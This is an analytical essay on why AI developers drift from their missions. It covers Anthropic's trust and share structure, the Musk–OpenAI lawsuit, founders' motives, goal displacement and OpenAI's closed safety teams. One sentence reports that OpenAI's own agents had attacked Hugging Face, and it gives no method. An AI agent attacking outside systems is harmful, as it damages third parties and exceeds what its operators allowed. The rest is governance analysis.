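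Public shareholders can vote on three directors and on general resolutions, but they can't win against four united founders. If no majority of the founders agrees, however, the founders' votes are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A vote, as Popular AI explains in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Seven founders can't tie on a yes-or-no question if they all vote, but six can, so one departure could let Class A shareholders decide a contested vote. The remaining founders would hold only about a fifth of that class.

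Founder control is also temporary. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the Class F share lapses once most of the founders have left, and that Anthropic would then have a staggered board, with only some directors up for election each year. A hostile investor would need several years to win the seats that shareholders elect, and would still lack a majority while the trust kept its four seats. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will run Anthropic once the share lapses.

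Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, likens Anthropic's structure to those of Meta, Musk's companies and the New York Times. The Times is the closest precedent for Anthropic's trust, because the Ochs-Sulzberger family elects most of its directors through a separate class of shares to protect its journalism. But the family has money invested in the paper, while Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake. Anthropic told investors that its structure has no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

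### How much power the trust has

The trust can't dismiss Anthropic's chief executive directly, and it has no authority over strategy or daily management. It can choose four of the seven directors, and a majority of a board can normally replace a chief executive. But if the other three directors side with the founders, one doubtful director among the trust's four is enough to defeat a proposal.

The trust hasn't always used its power. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), lists the directors as of 7 October 2026. Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan held three of the trust's four seats, and the fourth had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Narasimhan had joined only on 14 April, so all four seats were filled for about five weeks. The trust did not yet have its full majority when Anthropic's rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy took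 effect in February.

The empty seat left a board of six, with three directors from the trust and three from shareholders. At that time the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He could not have broken a tie over his own removal, but he could have broken one over releasing a model.

People have disputed for years whether others can overrule Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that it could do anything shareholders disliked. Anthropic's lawyers had described a provision that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders alter the trust without its trustees' consent. Defenders replied that the trust still has power even if that power has legal limits, and that a supermajority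 is hard to reach. Loops found no such override in the company's certificate of incorporation, which suggests it was in the unpublished trust agreement.

Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's prospectus now lets the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders and staff defeated their board by threatening to leave, and Anthropic has given a similar coalition a formal mechanism. Using it is less destructive than a mass resignation, and the founders cannot use it alone. But it weakens the trust in the kind of dispute that OpenAI's board lost.

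How the employees would vote is uncertain. Many joined Anthropic because of its promises about safety, so they might side with the trust against a reckless founder. But they also own shares, which, according to the Harvard chapter, is likely to make them favour profit. As Anthropic grows, the answer will depend increasingly on people who joined after it had made its original promises and become large and successful.

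### Samin's case against Anthropic

The AI safety advocate Mikhail Samin argues that nobody should rely on Anthropic's structure, even if its documents look strong. A company that must keep raising money, he says, will learn to anticipate what investors want, because refusing them makes the next funding round harder. Funders and partners can influence where it builds data centres, what it lobbies for and which governments it supplies. Trustees who only choose directors have little say over such decisions.

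Samin cites a 2025 message to staff about seeking money from Gulf states, in which Amodei admitted that the prospect of future investment would give those investors some soft power. Amodei wrote that Anthropic should hold firm if they asked for concessions, but Samin doubts that it would. He claims that Amazon's interests had already affected Anthropic's lobbying on SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on AI safety that would have made operators of large computing clusters check who their customers were.

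Samin could find no evidence that Hastings, whom the trust appointed, had taken a particular interest in the risk of AI causing human extinction. He feared that an unpublished agreement with investors might stop the trust's directors from dismissing the chief executive. Unnamed people told him that Anthropic's leaders do not base their real decisions on the wording of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

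Part of this case is hard to verify because the remarks about the leaders' thinking are second-hand. A company can also share a partner's view of a bill without obeying the partner. Anthropic eventually told California's governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, which Amazon's influence alone would not explain. Defenders of the trust say it is a backstop and was never meant to manage daily work. They say the trustees are consulted about changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy and receive reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before Anthropic releases it.

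The events of 2026 give Samin some support, since the trustees' involvement did not stop Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. The trustees may have agreed with the company's reasons, but if so, the trust offers no protection against changes its trustees find persuasive. Mowshowitz makes a related criticism, that the trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. Honest, independent and competent trustees could still approve decisions that people worried about catastrophe would reject.

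Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to postpone training its next model counts against Samin's prediction that the company will give way to pressure. But nothing public suggests that the trust forced the delay, so it is stronger evidence about the founders than about the legal structure. The same is true of Amodei's promise on the day of the listing, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, that Anthropic "will not bend to either business or political pressure". Few people could remove the founders for keeping that promise, and few could make them keep it.

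### Companies that foundations own

If the problem is how developers designed their structures, companies with older and better-tested structures should keep to their purposes longer. The best evidence comes from northern Europe, especially Denmark, where foundations control several of the largest companies. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, for example, has about 28% of the shares in the drug maker Novo Nordisk but about 77% of the votes. A founder who gives a company to a Danish foundation can't take it back, and a public authority supervises the foundation.

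Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, found that Danish foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies.

The design details seem to matter. Hansmann and Thomsen (2021), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, found that Danish companies performed better when the foundation's directors were more separate from the company's managers. They suggest that separation helps directors act like "virtual owners", who watch the company closely without running it. OpenAI's overlapping boards do badly by this standard. Anthropic's trustees are more separate, but according to the Harvard chapter, people who serve one-year terms seem unlikely to come to feel like owners, especially since two of the first five had already left without being replaced when it was written.

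This research has limits as a guide to AI developers. Founders usually donate companies that are already successful, so foundation ownership may not explain all of the companies' later strength. The studies also measure profit, borrowing and survival, and provide little evidence about harm to outsiders. A foundation that must preserve a brewery or a drug maker has much the same goal as the company's managers. But an AI developer's mission may require it to give up revenue or delay its best product, and no Danish study tests whether a foundation would insist on that.

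A foundation can overrule the board of a company it controls, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation did in October 2025. After the two disagreed about how quickly to change the board, the company's chair and six other directors announced that they would leave, and the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, took over as chair of the company. No large supplier offered jobs to the staff, and the company went on selling its medicines.

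The Novo Nordisk Foundation intervened because it thought the company had responded too slowly to its market, so it was pursuing commercial success and had no reason to fear investors. Novo Nordisk was also very profitable and would have kept its factories and patents even if some managers had resigned. OpenAI's board had similar legal power in 2023, but it controlled a company that was losing money, ran on another firm's computers and depended on researchers whom its rivals wanted to hire. A nonprofit parent is likely to be strongest when the business it controls can cover its own costs, which OpenAI still can't do.

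## Founders' control and personal incentives

Boards and trusts were meant to protect AI developers' missions, but some critics think the main threat came from the founders who had set those missions. In this account, founders want control, wealth or the distinction of building the first very powerful AI, and their companies drift when a stated goal conflicts with these ambitions. These critics see the cost of computing and the fear of rivals mostly as public justifications for the drift.

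If investors cause drift, a developer whose investors have little power should keep its promises for longer. If founders' own interests cause it, such a developer will still drift, its founders' principles will change when their own position does, and they will sometimes refuse money that would reduce their control. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI provides unusually good evidence on these points because it made public the founders' emails and private notes from 2017.

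### What Musk alleged

Musk sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in federal court in August 2024. He claimed he had donated to OpenAI on condition that it remain a non-profit and share its technology openly, and that its leaders had turned it into a business to enrich themselves. According to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*, he wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring. Fortune (2026) reported that he dropped his fraud claims on the eve of the trial, leaving two of his original 26 claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

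Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers set out the undisputed history in her pre-trial *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw, 2026). OpenAI's founders agreed in 2015 that it would not be "organized for the private gain of any person". Musk gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. By 2017 the founders worried that donations would never pay for the computers they needed, and they began to discuss creating a for-profit company.

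### The struggle for control in 2017

OpenAI's defence was that Musk had also wanted a for-profit company, as long as he ran it. OpenAI (2024) published messages to show that he had demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive. In one message Shivon Zilis, his go-between with OpenAI, described him as "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50% to 60%. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that under the plan he would have filled four of 12 board seats, and Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever one each. Musk told the jury that he expected his majority stake to shrink quickly as others invested.

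Musk registered a public benefit corporation for OpenAI on 15 September 2017. Five days later, after the talks went badly, he told the others by email that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying a non-profit. His position on the non-profit changed within a week of his losing the argument over control, as the founder account predicts. In 2025, while he was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose, he made an unsolicited $97 billion offer to take control of it.

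Musk's behaviour could still have been sincere. Someone who believes that AI may destroy humanity might accept a for-profit company that he can steer and oppose one that he can't. But the other founders said they refused his terms because giving one person control over such a technology would go against OpenAI's mission. Gonzalez Rogers seems to have seen their point. Axios quotes her telling the lawyers that some people would not want to "put the future of humanity in Mr. Musk's hands".

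Altman, Brockman and Sutskever also turned down money in order to keep control of OpenAI. Musk, one of its largest donors, later proposed merging it into his car company, Tesla, to pay for its research, and they rejected that too. A company driven only by its need for capital would have found those offers hard to refuse.

### Brockman's notes

Brockman's private notes are the most direct evidence of what any of the founders wanted. In September 2017 he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", and added that Musk's terms would ruin both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". In November he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions". He testified in May 2026 that his OpenAI stake might be worth more than $20 billion, perhaps closer to $30 billion.

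The two sides disagreed most about a note in which Brockman wrote that he could not say the founders were committed to the non-profit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" ("b-corp" was the founders' term for a public benefit corporation). Musk's lawyers took this as an admission of a secret plan, since Altman and Brockman had assured him in September that they wanted to continue with the non-profit. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI printed a longer extract and argued that Brockman was explaining why he would not make a promise he might break. According to OpenAI, Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever to accept terms that included two more board seats for him, and they never agreed.

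The longer extract helps OpenAI on some points. Brockman and Sutskever's first choice was a for-profit company with suitable controls, their second was a well-funded non-profit, and their third was to leave and start something new. Brockman also thought it would be "morally bankrupt" to convert OpenAI without Musk. But he also wrote that Musk could "correctly" say they had not been honest with him about wanting a for-profit company without him, and the context doesn't remove that admission.

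Musk's lawyers also quoted selectively. They presented his phrase "essentially philanthropic endeavor" as evidence that he wanted OpenAI to remain a charity, but in the call notes he was describing what a new for-profit company should be like.

Altman's later dealings with Musk were only partly candid. He sent Musk a draft of the terms for the for-profit arm in August 2018, and Musk did not reply. In March 2019 he told Musk that the arm's investors should "never expect a profit". Yet the order records a cap on profits "north of $250 billion", and Microsoft's first $1 billion investment gave it rights to as much as $20 billion. No evidence suggested that Altman had told Musk how high the cap was. Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, had wondered in 2018 whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans, and could not imagine that the donors had meant to fund those plans.

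### What the court decided

The trial lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. The case therefore left most questions about the founders' conduct open.

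| Claim | Who made it | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| A donor such as Musk may sue to enforce the purpose of his gifts | Musk | Accepted before the trial |
| His gifts came with conditions that OpenAI stay open and non-profit | Musk | Enough evidence for a trial, but no decision |
| Altman and Brockman deceived him about their plans | Musk | Enough evidence for a trial, but Musk dropped the claim |
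| OpenAI breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched its leaders | Musk | No decision on whether it did |
| Musk sued too late | OpenAI | Accepted |
| Musk's efforts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival should defeat his claims | OpenAI | No decision |

In her pre-trial order, Gonzalez Rogers wrote that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest" that he intended to deceive Musk. She did not find that he had, because at that stage a judge must interpret the evidence in favour of the party that wants a trial and decides only whether a reasonable jury might agree with that party.

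Musk said the court had ruled only on timing and that he would appeal. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the verdict confirmed the case was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but the jury never considered Musk's motives. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge thought an appeal would be difficult.

Musk could not appeal immediately because other parts of the case were unfinished, so he asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reported that she had not yet entered one and that he had filed no notice of appeal. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) shows that summer reports of Musk appealing referred to a separate trade-secrets case brought by xAI. His antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft continue. Gonzalez Rogers has expressed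 doubts about them because competition in AI is fierce, and in July she appointed another federal judge to mediate.

### Ambition and necessity at OpenAI

All four founders in the 2017 talks concluded that a non-profit could not raise enough money. Their agreement is weaker evidence that OpenAI needed a for-profit structure than it seems, because at least two of them also had financial reasons to want a stake. Brockman was thinking about how to make his first billion dollars, and OpenAI says that Musk wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a self-sustaining city on Mars. But Musk left the board in February 2018, and OpenAI created its for-profit arm a year later without him. If his ambition had been the main cause of the change, his departure should have slowed it. The need for capital is therefore a good explanation for why OpenAI took outside investment.

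Market pressure doesn't explain why OpenAI's founders fought so hard over who would be in charge, or why they told Musk so little about the profit cap. Ambition, or at least distrust of one another, fits those facts better. An account based on the founders' motives may therefore be more useful for understanding how OpenAI commercialised than why it did.

The 2025 restructuring is harder to interpret. Fortune (2025) attributes it to investors, who told Altman after the November 2023 board crisis that they never again wanted a non-profit board to be able to endanger their money. But the court record shows that in February 2022, 21 months before the crisis and nine months before ChatGPT came out, Altman had shared a plan with Microsoft to "remove" the non-profit from formal control. The idea therefore can't have originated with the investors' alarm in 2023.

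The plan may still have had a practical purpose. Its stated aim was to reduce "private benefit risk", the danger that the tax authorities would object to a charity serving private interests, and Altman was discussing it with his largest investor. Wealth is also a weak explanation for Altman's conduct. He received no shares in OpenAI when it restructured, although he has invested in companies that do business with it. If he had a personal motive, it was more likely control or the wish to be first.

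### The charge against Anthropic's founders

Some writers on AI safety accuse Anthropic's founders of advocating caution while speeding up the AI race. Much of their evidence comes from before Anthropic existed, when Dario Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her history of OpenAI that he wanted to build bigger models as fast as possible, though without releasing them immediately. For GPT-3 he wanted to use all 10,000 chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer, when a model trained on a few dozen chips was considered large. Some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually. In 2020 Amodei and several other future founders of Anthropic published research showing that models improve predictably with more data and computing power, which gave rivals a reason to spend more.

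Amodei's group offered three justifications. They thought that others would soon build such models anyway, and that if OpenAI was ahead, it would have time to make its models safe before anyone caught up. They also worried that a delay would let computing power accumulate until somebody used it all at once, producing a more sudden and dangerous jump in ability.

The critics reply that Google's leaders did not commit to very large language models until ChatGPT frightened them, so the race was not inevitable. OpenAI also began selling access to GPT-3 within months, which used up the extra time its lead was supposed to provide. Large chip purchases also encourage manufacturers to make more, so racing ahead may not reduce the stockpile of chips.

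The evidence about Google also weakens the critics' case against Amodei. If most rivals did little in response to GPT-3 and panicked over ChatGPT, which OpenAI released almost two years after he left, his publications did less to start the race than the critics claim, although his work did make ChatGPT possible.

Hao thinks Anthropic's founders split from OpenAI over power as well as safety, because Amodei wanted more control so that he could develop AI according to his own values. This is compatible with what the founders say, since people who care about safety and distrust Altman's judgement would want control for those reasons.

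Anthropic's early record is mixed. It trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research before releasing anything to the public. In March 2023 it wrote that it did not want to "advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". A month later the press obtained an investor pitch in which Anthropic proposed to spend a billion dollars on a model ten times more capable than any then available. Building it privately might have been consistent with the March statement, but Anthropic was raising the money to compete.

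Critics also ask how anyone who takes the dangers seriously can keep building AI. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Anthropic's prospectus also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks". His willingness to warn investors counts slightly against the idea that his public warnings are only marketing. It doesn't show that he has the right answer to the risk, since he could be sincere and still overrate how much better he would be than his competitors.

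### Control as a shield and as a dependency

A founder whom nobody can outvote can refuse investors who want to abandon the mission, which is why Anthropic's founders kept 50.1% of the votes on most matters when it went public. But the mission then depends on the founders staying and keeping their convictions. A founder with a 5% chance each year of leaving or changing his mind has about a 40% chance of doing so within ten years. Nolan lists Amodei's reputation among the notable risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus, so the company's dependence on him concerns its investors too.

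Mark Zuckerberg has controlled Meta for years because his shares carry ten votes each. In July 2024 he published an essay calling open-source AI "the path forward" and arguing that models anyone can download and modify would be safer as well as good for Meta. A year later he wrote that more advanced AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced.

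No shareholder could have forced Zuckerberg to change his position, so the shift fits the founder account's prediction that drift can happen where investors are weak. But he had allowed for such a change in 2024, when he said Meta would stop open-sourcing its models if their abilities made doing so irresponsible. Safety may have been his real reason, or he may have wanted to keep a valuable advantage from competitors. He had also argued in 2024 that openness cost Meta little because it did not sell access to its models. That reason would no longer apply to a company that hoped to sell access.

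Zuckerberg responded to shareholders' concerns even though he controlled Meta. After its share price collapsed in 2022, partly because of his spending on virtual reality, he dismissed 11,000 employees and cut costs.

Musk's position at xAI was even stronger, because he founded, led and partly funded it. He registered the company in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation. State records show that xAI had given up this status by May 2024, about ten weeks after he first sued OpenAI for betraying its mission. xAI did not announce the change. Investors may have had some influence, since xAI was raising $6 billion that spring, but the legal form was probably not the obstacle, because Anthropic had already raised billions as a public benefit corporation.

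Musk had also signed an open letter in March 2023 asking all developers to pause work on their most powerful systems for at least six months. ppb1701, a blogger who followed the trial, counts the founding of xAI that same year among Musk's contradictions. Musk said he would have preferred a pause but didn't think it was realistic. Amodei's group gave a similar reason for scaling up GPT-3, and outsiders can't tell from the words alone whether either man meant it.

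Founder control seems to make a developer's conduct depend more on who the founder is. Founders dominated both Anthropic and xAI, but in the July 2026 AI Safety Index, Anthropic came first and xAI received an F. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI's future depends on "a remarkably small group of powerful tech figures" and their rivalries. A well-intentioned founder may be the best protection a company's mission can have, but the public has no way to choose the founder.

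### Inferring motives

The same decision can come from ambition, sincere belief or necessity, and people often have more than one motive. Brockman recorded all three in his notes within a few weeks. Some decisions are still better evidence of motive than others. For illustration, suppose an observer initially considers each motive equally likely to be the main one, then learns of one of the two decisions below. The percentages are assumptions about how often founders with each motive would make that decision.

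| Decision | If ambitious | If sincere | If forced by necessity | Observer's new view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creates a for-profit arm to raise money | 90% | 80% | 90% | Ambition 35%, sincerity 31%, necessity 35% |
| Gives up personal control when money is available without doing so | 5% | 40% | 10% | Ambition 9%, sincerity 73%, necessity 18% |

Creating a for-profit arm reveals almost nothing about a founder's motives, because nearly any founder short of money would do it. Giving up control voluntarily is much stronger evidence, because few ambitious founders would do it. Public statements are usually weak evidence, since founders would claim to be serving the mission whatever their motives.

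Private records from before a dispute are more useful. Brockman wrote his notes for himself, and they show a concern with money that is missing from OpenAI's public statements. But they cover only one founder, and lawyers on both sides chose which passages to emphasise. Emails between founders reveal less, because each writer had a reason to reassure or pressure the others.

Founders' behavior after the pressure eases would also help to separate the motives. A founder who loosened a promise only because money was short should restore it once money is plentiful, while one who wanted control all along would find a new reason to keep the looser version. Researchers could also compare a company's conduct before and after a founder leaves, but OpenAI after Musk is so far the only prominent case among American developers, and the company was changing rapidly anyway.

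Among these developers, Anthropic's founders have come closest to giving up control voluntarily, because they created the Long-Term Benefit Trust when investors had no obvious reason to ask for it. That is better evidence of their sincerity than anything they have written, although they gave up less than it seems because they can overrule the trust with employees' support.

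## How internal organisation displaces goals

An organisation's goals can also change through routine decisions about budgets, targets, hiring and promotion. If this account is right, a developer could drift even with sincere founders and patient investors. Much of the theory comes from studies of political parties and government offices, which have no shareholders.

### Means that become ends

In *Political Parties* (1911), the German-born sociologist Robert Michels asked why a few officials ran the socialist parties that demanded democracy. His main example was Germany's Social Democratic Party, which had built up a large staff, newspapers and funds. The officials' jobs depended on the party's survival, so they avoided confrontations with the state that might destroy the party. Michels concluded that the party, which began as a means to social change, had become an end in itself. In 1914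 its members of parliament voted to fund the First World War, although the party had long opposed militarism. The vote is consistent with his theory, but patriotism and fear of Russia also influenced it.

The American sociologist Robert Merton described another version, which he called the displacement of goals, in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). An office trains its officials to follow rules and rewards them for it, and they come to value the rules for their own sake, even when following them defeats the purpose. At an AI developer, safety staff might complete every required test without asking whether the tests would catch anything. But Merton's theory predicts rigid rules, and AI developers have mostly loosened theirs. Michels's version fits them better, because in it growth and survival replace the original purpose.

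Alnoor Ebrahim, who noticed that OpenAI had dropped "safely" from its mission, has also studied organisations that pursue both a social aim and revenue. *The governance of social enterprises* (2014), which he wrote with Julie Battilana and Johanna Mair, distinguishes organisations whose paying customers are also the people they exist to help, such as a lender to poor households, from those that sell to one group in order to help another. When the groups are separate, managers can learn little from sales about whether they are achieving the mission, so they can neglect it while the business appears healthy. AI safety mostly falls into this second category, because many of the people a safeguard protects never buy anything from the developer.

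In *Anchors Aweigh* (2019), Matthew Grimes, Trenton Williams and Eric Zhao treated mission drift as a perceived mismatch between what an organisation does and the identity it claims. They did not assume that drift is a failure, since an organisation may have to change to survive. On this view, an executive and a researcher who resigns can sincerely disagree about whether a decision betrayed the mission.

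### Targets, hiring and exits

A company can measure its revenue every week, but not the accidents it prevented. Suppose a team could spend each quarter on safety work that removes a 2% chance of an accident costing 100, or on a feature that brings in 1. On average, the safety work is worth 2, twice as much as the feature. But a manager who chooses the feature for ten quarters in a row has an 82% chance of never seeing an accident. A company that promotes people on results would reward more than four such managers for every one who had an accident.

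The law does little to correct this. A public benefit corporation has to report on its public purpose, but its board decides which benefits and harms to include, as Ebrahim points out.

Hiring can change the prevailing beliefs in a company even if no employee changes their mind. Suppose 80 of a developer's first 100 employees joined for its mission, but only 30% of the next 900 did. The committed share falls from 80% to 35%. Suppose also that 20% of committed employees then leave each year because they object to what they see, compared with 10% of the others. If the company replaces everyone who leaves from the same pool of recruits, the committed share will gradually approach 18%. This is well below the 30% among new recruits because committed employees leave faster.

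These numbers are illustrative, and no developer has published a survey that would supply real ones. The calculation also assumes that people who object leave and have no influence afterwards.

### Superalignment and the 20% promise

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control future AI systems more capable than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led it, and OpenAI promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and the company closed the team and reassigned its remaining staff of about 25.

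In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites half a dozen people who knew the team's work and said it had received far less than promised. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and its leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. Bob McGrew, a research vice-president, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. According to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation, the team got 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power.

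The promise was too vague to check year by year. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the total in the fourth year. On the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise in May 2024. But it closed the team after ten months, so the team could never receive the larger share.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's chip shortage began. Five said access to chips got worse after the November 2023 board crisis. Sutskever never returned to work after the crisis, and they thought he was the only team member with enough influence to get chips for it. If they are right, the promise depended on one executive's influence rather than on a rule. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the beginning, which would mean that OpenAI's leaders never gave the promise much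 priority.

After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman defended an approach to safety with more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. That is a respectable scientific position, and it could explain why they didn't want to give the team a fifth of OpenAI's chips. It doesn't explain why OpenAI had promised the chips less than a year earlier, or why it didn't publicly revise the promise before the team collapsed.

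### The teams that OpenAI closed

OpenAI has since closed or divided several other teams, and they differed in how much they could affect the release of a model.

| Team | Its work | What happened | Influence over releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling future AI | Closed in May 2024 | None reported |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence | Closed after its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024 | Advice only |
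| Mission Alignment | Promoting OpenAI's stated mission | Closed by February 2026 | None reported |
| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks and designing ways to contain them | Divided by subject in late July 2026, though OpenAI denies disbanding it | Judged how dangerous a model was, but senior executives decided what to do |

Brundage wrote when he left that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for artificial general intelligence. Mission Alignment had only seven employees, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, and all of them moved to other teams. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned five months later. Gizmodo describes the team as apparently the successor to Superalignment, but Superalignment did technical research, while Mission Alignment promoted the mission inside the company.

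Closing these teams removed groups whose job was to raise the questions that product teams had least reason to raise. That loss matters more if Michels is right, because officials who depend on growth are unlikely to raise those questions themselves. None of the teams could forbid a release, however. Under OpenAI's safety framework, the chief executive can still release a dangerous model, and the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt its release.

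OpenAI's changes in July 2026 affected staff closer to release decisions. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, placed the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of both research and safety. In a memo that WIRED obtained, he gave as a reason that OpenAI was "training models at a much faster cadence" and that the time between releases had shortened. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. The merger may help safety staff see problems earlier, but it also makes one executive responsible for both research and the safety checks that may slow it.

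The Financial Times reported that OpenAI also disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of the month. OpenAI denied this to The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026) and said that the leaders responsible for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle the risks by subject. According to The Next Web, nobody appears to have lost their job.

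Dividing the work has some advantages. Managers can ignore a central team's warnings more easily than warnings from colleagues who build the model, and risk specialists who work beside engineers may learn about problems sooner. But no team now has a complete picture of a model's dangers, and OpenAI's rivals, regulators and staff can't point to a named group that failed to raise an alarm.

OpenAI slowed work on its next model in August, after finding that the model's cyber abilities might have reached the most dangerous level in its framework. The slowdown came a few weeks after the Preparedness team was divided, which suggests that the team was not the only thing restraining the company. Outsiders can therefore infer little from the division about how OpenAI will behave. The slowdown also came after OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face, when going ahead would have been unusually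 risky for the company's reputation.

### What departures can show

Many people working on safety have left OpenAI. Fortune (2024) named eight researchers, including co-founder John Schulman, who had left besides Sutskever and Leike. One departure can lead to others. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher, said that OpenAI's culture had changed after important colleagues left, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*.

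Some of those who resigned in 2026 gave public reasons, and the reasons support different explanations of drift.

| Who left | Work | Reason given | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February | Led safeguards research | "Pressures to set aside what matters most" | Internal organisation, though he named no particular event |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February | Research | Advertising in ChatGPT | Platform decay |
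| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September | Trained models | For-profit companies are racing towards AI that improves itself | Investors and race dynamics |
| David Robinson, OpenAI, October | Led the writing of safety reports | A culture of confidence that rushes from launch to launch | Internal organisation |

Sharma's words come from Tech Brew (2026), which also reports that he planned to study poetry. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he gave no specific reason for leaving, so it is unclear which pressures he meant.

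Robinson's account is the most useful for the organisational explanation. In an Atlantic essay that Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes at length, he describes a safety approach that begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He thinks OpenAI's staff have succeeded through extreme confidence, which makes humility unnatural to them. This explanation has more to do with hiring and promotion than with greed. He wants developers to draw on safety expertise from other fields. OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside evaluators and pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Robinson described the company's safety work to the public, but nothing in his account suggests that he could delay a launch.

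Coxon blames the market more directly. He had worked on early-stage model training for three years at OpenAI and a few months at Anthropic. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he told AFP, in *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026), that it was crazy for profit-making companies to build AI, and that only political action would slow them down. He resigned before his Anthropic shares became his own, so his protest cost him those shares. He still owned OpenAI shares, and after public mockery he promised to give the proceeds to AI safety organisations.

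Departures are also hard to interpret because many people leave technology companies. The Next Web cites a count of twelve executives who left OpenAI in 2026. Fidji Simo stepped down because of illness, and other departures seem to have had little to do with safety. One person told Axios that the departures were a long-overdue removal of weak leaders (*OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026). Resignations show goal displacement only if people who object leave more often than everyone else, and nobody outside the companies has the figures to check.

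The people who speak publicly are also unrepresentative. Kahn reports that until 2024 OpenAI made departing staff sign agreements that put their vested shares at risk if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about this provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it. Even so, the silence of people who left earlier is weak evidence of what they thought, and some of the later rise in public criticism may reflect greater freedom to speak.

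Employees who object do not always leave. After Coxon resigned from Anthropic, senior staff who remained publicly endorsed his warning, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Many employees and some leaders had already signed a letter asking the industry to coordinate its pace. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that staff objections have influence because companies fear losing talent and struggling to recruit more. If so, someone who stays and complains may do more than someone who leaves, at least while skilled researchers are scarce. However, shares give employees a reason to stay and keep quiet.

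### Anthropic's reassigned engineers

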